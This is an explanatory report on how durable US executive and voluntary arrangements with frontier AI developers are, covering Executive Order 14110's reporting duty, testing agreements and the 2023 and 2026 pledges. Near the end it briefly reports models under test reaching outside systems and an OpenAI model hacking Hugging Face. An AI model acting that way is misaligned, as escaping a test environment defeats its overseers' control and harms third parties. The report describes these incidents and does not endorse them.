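# How durable are US government arrangements with AI developers that rest on no statute, and can they back promises to other states?

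## What are these arrangements, and why would a foreign government care about them?

Non-statutory arrangements between the US government and AI developers rest on executive action or the parties' consent rather than a law Congress wrote for the purpose. They include companies' public pledges to the White House, memoranda that let government staff test new models, and presidential orders. Since 2023 they have been the government's main way of dealing with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has debated a statute but has not passed one. When six companies signed new pledges in September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the pact as a stopgap, with President Donald Trump still opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse.

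Private firms build America's frontier AI models. The liberal think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American labs with a clear lead, and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other US companies working on such models. This makes AI an awkward subject for diplomacy, because a president who promises another state to retire missiles is dealing with government property, while AI models belong to shareholders. Whether the president promises openness (your hospitals and ministries will keep access to our models) or restraint (no American company will release a dangerous model untested), he or she has to be able to get the companies to comply.

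Foreign governments got a concrete reason to worry about openness in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress adds that the whole public lost access. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an issue of the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy discusses the new American oversight system in terms of access to frontier models and "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to run on AI that it controls. Foreign governments also have reason to care about restraint, because Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, which could be used against computers in any country.

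### From the promise to the proof

A president might promise another government that no American developer will release a top model until US government testers have examined it. That promise would be worthless unless four conditions held.

1. *The promise to the foreign state.* Often this is a political commitment, a promise between states that is not binding under international law. It gives the president no new power over any company.
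2. *The domestic instrument.* The government therefore needs something at home that reaches the developers: a pledge, an agreement, an order, a rule or a law.
3. *The company's behavior.* Someone at the company has to hand over the model, early enough and in a form that testers can use.
4. *The evidence that the foreign state can see.* The other government needs some way to learn that the testing took place.

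The fourth link is easy to forget because everyone inside the arrangement already knows whether it works. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for government review of new models before release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. A day later officials met the companies, and 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the White House would show the details to the companies present but not to the public. A foreign ministry that wanted to know what American developers had agreed to would have had to ask and trust the answer.

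### Six instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Most of what follows depends on the second link. The instruments differ in what they can make a company do, and even more in how easily someone can end them.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | At once | None |
| Testing agreement | Either party | As fast as its terms allow | Whatever the parties wrote into it |
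| Executive order | The sitting president | The same day | A new signed order |
| Executive order resting on an older statute | The sitting president; Congress can also cancel its legal effect | The same day, if the president acts | A new signed order, or an act of Congress |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it; Congress can also cancel it | Usually months or years | A public proposal, a comment period and a reasoned final rule |
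| Statute | Congress | Usually months or years | A new statute, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers |

Courts can strike down any of the last four if someone with standing sues and wins.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company to a government. In July 2023 seven companies made eight such commitments to President Joe Biden's White House, the first of which was security testing before release. The privacy group EPIC pointed out, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), that the White House had described no way to enforce them. A company can stop keeping such a pledge without anyone revoking it and, unless an outsider is checking, without anyone noticing. A company that advertises a practice it has abandoned does risk a deception case under consumer-protection law, but that would be for misleading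 customers, and breaking a promise to the president carries no penalty of its own. Trump called the September 2026 pledges "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing them.

Testing agreements are more specific. They are negotiated documents, usually memoranda of understanding, under which a developer lets a government body examine its models. That body is a small institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute from 2023 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) abbreviates to CAISSI. The "SI" is official usage. Trump ordered federal agencies to rebrand AI as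 "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend and is not an enforceable contract, so either side can generally withdraw. NIST's announcements mention no fixed term or notice period. The parties can also change the terms of an existing agreement. When NIST added three more companies in May 2026, it said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's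 AI Action Plan.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for Congress's research service, that a president can normally revoke an existing order immediately, for any reason, without consulting the other branches. Drafts customarily go through the White House budget office and the Attorney General under an order President Kennedy signed in 1962, but a president who skips this process faces no legal consequence. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Agencies had by then spent more than a year acting on it, and revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing his advisers to review those actions and identify any that conflicted with the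 new policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*).

An executive order's reach depends on the source of its authority. Richards gives two possible sources, the president's own constitutional powers and power that Congress has delegated. The president's own powers mostly reach his staff and rarely extend to private industry. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against him. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, stays within that limit. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, describes the order's central task as designing a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any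 mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have required licensing without either an existing statute, which Trump did not invoke, or a new one.

An order can bind companies if it rests on an existing statute. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require certain developers to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior. While it lasts, such an order has more force than one without a statute behind it, but a president can revoke it just as easily. The main difference is that the statute remains in force after the order is revoked, so a later president can sign a similar order without going to Congress.

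Regulations usually take a long time to issue or repeal. An agency issues them under authority granted by statute, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, take public comments and justify its final decision. The same steps apply to repeal, so a new president who dislikes a rule can tell the agency to start the process but cannot repeal the rule by signing an order. Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly by passing a resolution that the president signs. Congress has also exempted export controls, which matter a good deal for AI, from most of these procedural steps, so the Commerce Department can impose or withdraw them far faster than an ordinary rule.

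A statute is the most durable form of arrangement because a president cannot repeal or amend one alone. The Federation of American Scientists made this point in *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*, drawing on congressional researchers, when Trump first came to office. Congress can also make an existing executive order this durable by codifying it, which means writing its terms into law. It did so with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, so a president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the statute's procedure and meet its conditions.

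### Why a president cannot bind the next one

Each president has the same powers, so a new president can sign an order undoing whatever a predecessor did by order. A clause forbidding repeal would not prevent this, because the successor could revoke the clause along with the rest of the order.

In an example from Richards, President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors in April 1992 to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that one in January 2009. All three acted within weeks of taking office. Presidents can also replace their own orders, as Obama did in 2015 with one he had issued in 2009.

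However, an order does not lapse when the president who issued it leaves office. Wilhelm, another analyst at the research service, quotes a White House counselor who in 2008 described a new order as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with". Later presidents often keep all or most of an order. Clinton's 1993 order on how the White House reviews regulations kept many basic features of Ronald Reagan's, and later presidents amended Clinton's version. An order may last for decades if successive presidents find it useful, even though any of them can revoke it.

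Congress cannot bind a later Congress either, but statutes last longer than executive orders because more people have to agree to repeal them. A president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes majorities in both chambers and the president's agreement, or two-thirds of both chambers without it.

### Three ways to ask whether an arrangement lasted

There are three ways to judge whether an arrangement has lasted, and they can give different answers. Formal survival means the document that created the arrangement is still in force. Working continuity means the activity, such as testing or reporting, still takes place. Outside visibility means people beyond the government and the company, including foreign states, can see that the activity takes place and what it finds.

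Suppose that a developer called Northgate signs a memorandum letting a government lab test each new model, and that the lab posts a short summary of each test. A new administration cancels the memorandum. Northgate's engineers like getting free reports of their mistakes, so they keep sending models and the lab keeps testing them, but nobody posts summaries any more. The arrangement has kept its working continuity but lost its formal survival and its outside visibility, so a foreign diplomat who follows the news will wrongly conclude that the testing stopped. Now suppose instead that the administration leaves the memorandum in place but lays off the lab's staff. The diplomat can still cite a valid agreement, but the testing has stopped.

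Of the three, a foreign government mostly cares about working continuity. It usually has to judge that from whatever it can see.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House | EPIC |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for some developers | National Law Review |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | NIST |
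| January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 and orders a review of actions taken under it | National Law Review |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department statement |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the institute | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for government review of models before release | Reddy |
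| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Center for American Progress |
| August 2026 | The White House completes the voluntary framework and does not publish it | Constantin |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" | Duball |

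## What happened to mandatory reporting when Executive Order 14110 was revoked?

President Trump ended mandatory federal reporting by AI developers on 20 January 2025, when he revoked Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 of the order had required the reporting, whereas the July 2023 pledges and the later testing agreements depended on the developers' consent.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the commerce secretary to start requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. The reports were to come from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to, and from anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster.

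The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or the economy, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing them.

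Such abilities are hard to predict before training, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

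Developers had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from intruders and hackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were guarding them;
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

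The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting. Read literally, section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not clearly oblige a company that had run no tests to start running them. It also gave the government no power to delay or block a model, so a company could report that its model was very good at designing pathogens and release it the next day without breaching this part of the order.

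### How large is a training run of 10^26 operations?

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The order's own cluster threshold gives a feel for the size. A cluster that only just qualified would perform at most 10^20 operations per second, so a training run at the model threshold would take:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters never reach their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the same job takes about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. A single H100 running at 40 percent would take about 7,900 years to do the same job.

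It also helps to compare the threshold with a real model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 percent of the threshold. Meta would have crossed it by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. The biological threshold is far lower, at 10^23 operations, which the cluster above could reach in 17 minutes at full speed.

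### Where the power came from

The Defense Production Act has three active titles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Title III lets the government use loans, subsidies and purchases to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

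The AI reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from any person, by regulation, subpoena or other means, to administer the Act. This includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has long used this power to survey defense suppliers.

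The order's drafters worded section 4.2 to fit the Defense Production Act. The section's stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". "Availability" is a term from industrial supply, the Act's subject, but "safe" goes well beyond that, and much of the later legal argument was about whether the Act could extend so far.

### What Commerce had collected by January 2025

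On 29 January 2024, a day after the order's deadline, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, including on their safety tests. The bureau later mentioned a pilot survey from earlier in 2024, probably the same exercise. Commerce did not publish the answers or name the companies that gave them. This secrecy was by design, since the Act generally stops the government from publishing information that companies supply in confidence. In the terms used earlier, the duty had working continuity for about a year and almost no outside visibility. Foreign governments had no way to check whether anyone was complying.

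In September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation to make the reporting a regular requirement. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes the main terms. Companies would report every quarter on activities planned for the next six months. The model threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, but the minimum network speed for a covered cluster would have risen from just over 100 gigabits per second to 300, excluding some slower clusters. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions.

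Commerce's proposed reporting rule never took effect. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, which left the Biden administration about 14 weeks to finish the rule. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Commerce had not finalized it when Trump took office, and does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. Revoking the order would not have automatically repealed a final rule.

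### Did any model reach the threshold?

By 20 January 2025, no developer had publicly disclosed a general-purpose model above the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and Llama 3.1, among the largest models whose training figures were public, was well below it. This partly supports an argument sometimes made by people who think the revocation had little effect, that no model ever crossed the threshold and so there was nothing to report. Most leading developers did not publish their figures, though, so the claim rests on outside estimates.

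It is wrong about biology. EvolutionaryScale reported in June 2024 that training the largest version of its protein model ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, had taken about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold for biological models.

It is also wrong about the duty, which covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training used several times 10^26 operations. Elon Musk had announced in early January that the main phase of training was complete. So a run well over the threshold took place while the order was in force, and xAI should have been reporting on it. Whether it did is not public. The duty ended just as general-purpose models were starting to cross the threshold, roughly when it would have become most useful.

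### Two orders in three days

Executive Order 14148, reprinted for Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 is the 59th on the list. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

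Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, refers to Biden's order as already revoked, though people sometimes credit it with the revocation. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) required the White House advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy of enhancing American AI dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and to grant companies every available exemption until they had done so.

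If the reporting rule had been final, the exemption clause would have directed Commerce to grant any exemptions the rule allowed while it worked on repeal. The rule might then have remained valid without requiring anything of companies. The order set no deadline for the review as a whole and did not require the advisers to publish their findings.

### What ended, what stalled and what the White House replaced

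The reporting duty ended immediately because it depended on a standing presidential instruction to the commerce secretary. Other Biden-era AI directives had different legal bases, so their outcomes differed.

In January 2024, Commerce also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. Like the reporting rule, this proposal came from section 4.2 of the order, but Biden explained in a message to Congress that it rested on the president's emergency economic powers and a national emergency over cyberattacks. Trump wrote to Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect even though the AI order had been revoked. The power to require these reports therefore survived, but Commerce did not adopt the proposal.

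The White House budget office had issued two memoranda telling federal agencies how to use and buy AI. Executive Order 14179 gave the office 60 days to revise them, and the office issued replacements on 3 April 2025, about ten days late. The new versions dropped a good deal but kept chief AI officers, public inventories of how agencies use AI, and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The memoranda were replaced partly because a 2020 law required the budget office to issue guidance of this kind, whereas no statute required anyone to collect reports from developers.

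In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence work. It is not among the 78 items that Trump revoked on his first day through Executive Order 14148. That order also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The recommendations did not have to be public, so the memorandum's absence from the list does not show whether Trump revoked it later.

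In its last week, the Biden administration issued a chip export rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The rule also controlled the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the reporting requirement. It was a finished regulation under an export-control statute, and it remained in place after the inauguration. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

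The chip rule is the best guide to what would have happened to a final reporting rule. It outlasted the reporting duty by less than four months before the government decided not to enforce it. Turning the duty into a regulation would have made it last longer and perhaps forced the new administration to explain itself, but the reports would probably still have stopped.

### The arguments over revoking it

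Supporters of the revocation had two main complaints, about burden and about legal authority.

The burden argument is that reporting duties slow down companies in a race with China, and that computing power is a crude measure of danger. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the rule's reliance on computing thresholds. The objection has some merit, since a small model can be dangerous and a huge one harmless, and a fixed threshold catches more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. But the order required the commerce secretary to update the criteria regularly, and Covington observed that the requirements might not affect most AI systems. Companies that could afford a run of 10^26 operations in 2024 could also afford to file a quarterly report.

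The complaint about authority is stronger. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that Biden had based AI testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War law. Asking a company how many chips it has and where they are looks a lot like the surveys Commerce has long run, but asking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon looks more like product safety regulation, which Congress has not authorized for AI. Defenders could reply that an unsafe or stolen model is of little use to national defense, so the government needs safety information to assess supply. No court ruled on this before Trump revoked the order, and a president who revived the reporting requirements might well have to defend them in court.

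The Trump administration, however, is in a weak position to make this complaint. Trump invoked the Act in March 2025 to increase mineral production and again in April 2026 for natural gas, according to the research service's overview. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more consistent and objects to administrations of both parties using the Act as a general-purpose economic tool.

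The case against the revocation is that it ended the only federal requirement that companies report how they train their strongest models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had argued that this information was vital for checking that the models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. Voluntary testing can provide part of it by showing what a nearly finished model can do, but it need not reveal what a company plans to train next year, where its computing clusters are, or how well it guards its weights.

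Voluntary arrangements also don't cover companies that stay out of them. The reporting duty had applied to xAI whether or not it consented, but xAI was not among the seven companies that made pledges in July 2023, and it did not sign a testing agreement until May 2026. For more than 15 months after the revocation, no known federal arrangement gave the government regular information about xAI's training, although the company was running some of the world's largest clusters.

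It is harder to judge how much the government lost in practice. It has not publicly described any decision it made because of one of these reports. The reports may have contained little of interest, or a year may have been too short for them to matter. On balance, the critics seem right that the ability to require reports was worth having, mostly because the relevant training runs were only beginning, but there is little evidence that it was already doing much good.

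The federal government has not replaced the reporting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, resemble those in Biden's order, but access to models under the new order is voluntary. The closest successor is a California law, SB 53, passed in 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office.

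### The Defense Production Act after the revocation

The statute remained in force after the order was revoked, so the president can still demand information under section 705. The survey regulations that the 2024 proposal would have amended predate the order and also remain, so Commerce could send developers a new survey if a president asked for one.

That assumes the Act is in force, which has become less certain lately. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Congress then renewed the Act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later until 30 September.

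The Act currently expires on 11 December 2026. Congress set that date in a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) only replaces one date with another, in a list of extensions that also covers grain inspection and passport fees. As of 5 December, Congress had apparently not extended the Act again.

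The DPA Modernization Act would renew the expiring provisions for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but in August it still had no companion bill in the Senate. The bill would also limit the president's discretion over Title I, the contract-priority power. The AI reporting duty did not rely on that power.

If the Act lapses on 11 December, it would be unclear whether the government could still require companies to report information. The sunset clause exempts a few sections from expiry, but not section 705, which contains this power. Yet section 705 grants the power for as long as the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that this lets it keep demanding reports until December 2028, but a company would have a reasonable case for refusing.

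## Did companies keep their voluntary commitments after the White House changed hands?

No company appears to have publicly withdrawn the promises it made to the Biden White House in 2023. The promised practices that outsiders can see, such as safety testing and published model reports, mostly continued after January 2025. But nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and nobody seems to have checked it systematically since Trump took office.

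### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments. In brief, companies would:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities and societal risks, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders;
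4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much easier to break than others. A company either runs a bounty program or doesn't, but almost any AI company could claim to be keeping the eighth commitment. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* quotes Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America, who did not consider the commitments "game-changing", and notes that companies would probably have worked on many of these things anyway.

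Sixteen companies signed the commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The second group signed a slightly looser text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) keeps the same eight items but adds qualifiers. For example, companies had to test for a given risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also changes which models count. In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September text instead compares each new model with the same company's previous best. This change made sense for a company like Salesforce, which might never build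 anything stronger than GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little.

The July wording leaves open whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a model comes out. The commitments cover nearly every major model released since 2024 if it means July 2023, but only models that beat everything else on the market if it means the release date.

In a sentence that appears in both texts, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither text gives an end date or mentions who is president. Biden's staff expected the wait to be fairly short. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the administration would push Congress for the power to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*. Congress never granted that power, so commitments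 meant as a stopgap became open-ended.

A company could now argue that California's SB 53 has met the condition, at least for safety testing and reporting. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's implementation of the law to matter well beyond the state. But SB 53 does not cover watermarks or bounties, and no signatory seems to have claimed that the law ended the 2023 commitments.

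### A pledge whose recipient has left office

Trump could not have revoked the pledges on his first day because they were the companies' promises, not presidential documents. The review he ordered three days later did not clearly cover them either, since it applied to actions taken under Biden's executive order, and the first seven companies had signed three months before that order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments "were not undone".

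So the pledges formally survived, but that was an easy test. Someone who receives a promise normally asks about progress, complains about lapses, or releases the other side from it. The Trump administration does not appear to have done any of this with the 2023 pledges. The public had no way to demand an answer, even if one could say that the companies had really made their promises to the public rather than to a particular administration.

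Zients promised that the Biden White House would enforce the commitments with every means the federal government had, and said legislation was also needed (Michigan Public 2023). Those means presumably included government contracts, investigations and the threat of regulation. In January 2025 they all passed to a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop to expect "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest".

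Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, FedScoop also asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration, and Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI. The article quotes no answer from the other seven.

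Three of the 16 companies gave clear answers. I would not read the others' silence as withdrawal, since a company hoping for good relations with Trump had an obvious reason not to advertise that it still followed a Biden program.

 

A foreign ministry that had made the same round of calls would still have learned very little.

### How well were companies keeping them before the handover?

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check, which covers the period just before Trump took office. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Scoring 16 companies required 480 decisions.

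A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had taken the action being scored. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest, and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

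The average score was 53%.

| Signed | Scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

OpenAI scored 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored 13%, or four points. The six highest-scoring companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

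Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a program to catch insider threats. Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, but that average is inflated because many of those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

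Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for keeping the promise to share information with the government. They got it for signing testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which were more specific than the original commitments.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the sixth commitment clearly promised published reports on models, so a company could have kept most of the others and still scored badly. This matters most for weight security, where a careful company has good reason not to describe its defenses. The scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

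The data also stop 20 days before the inauguration, so the 53% is only a baseline for measuring the effect of the change of president. To measure that effect, someone would have to apply the same 30 indicators to documents from 2025 or 2026. Apparently nobody has, although Wang and colleagues published their scores and reasons, which would make it fairly easy. The study has no score from before July 2023 either, so it can't show how much of this behavior the pledges caused.

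### What happened after January 2025?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that the company had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Co-founder Jack Clark responded that Anthropic still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By 28 August, Anthropic's transparency page again listed them, as the fourth of eight sets of voluntary commitments.

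The July 2026 version of that page describes many of the practices promised in 2023, including outside testing, bug bounties and a published report with each new model family. Anthropic labels most groups of practices with the pledges they relate to, repeatedly citing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a G7 code of conduct but never the 2023 White House commitments. This omission is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped them, because the August 2025 labels also left them out, even though the list at the end of that version included them. The 2026 labels still include a different Biden-era pledge, on image-based sexual abuse.

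Anthropic probably kept most of its promises throughout. The episode is more worrying for what it implies about pledges in general, because the first public sign that a company has withdrawn one might be a paragraph missing from its website that a small nonprofit happens to notice. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the company had withdrawn a pledge or just redesigned its website until it explained the change.

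For the other large developers, the most useful evidence is how they handled the sixth commitment, because anyone can check whether a report exists. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental and as its most intelligent model yet, and published the model card about three weeks later. The commitment sets no deadline, so Google arguably kept it, but people used the model for those weeks without the promised safety information.

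OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Whether this broke the July 2023 commitment depends on whether new models are to be compared with those of 2023 or with the best available at release, which the text leaves unclear. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models on the market. This ambiguity makes it difficult to establish a breach or to rely on the commitment.

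Meta published a model card for Llama 4 that same month. It listed the main dangers Meta had tested for, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but gave few results. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly since the handover whether it still stands by the 2023 text. These gaps do not amount to a general retreat, and Trump's election does not explain all of them, since companies also published late or thin reports under Biden.

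Outsiders learned about some more serious problems in other ways. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. The 2023 commitments did little to address such incidents, in which a model got out of a test environment, because they dealt mainly with testing before public release and preventing theft of model weights.

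### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

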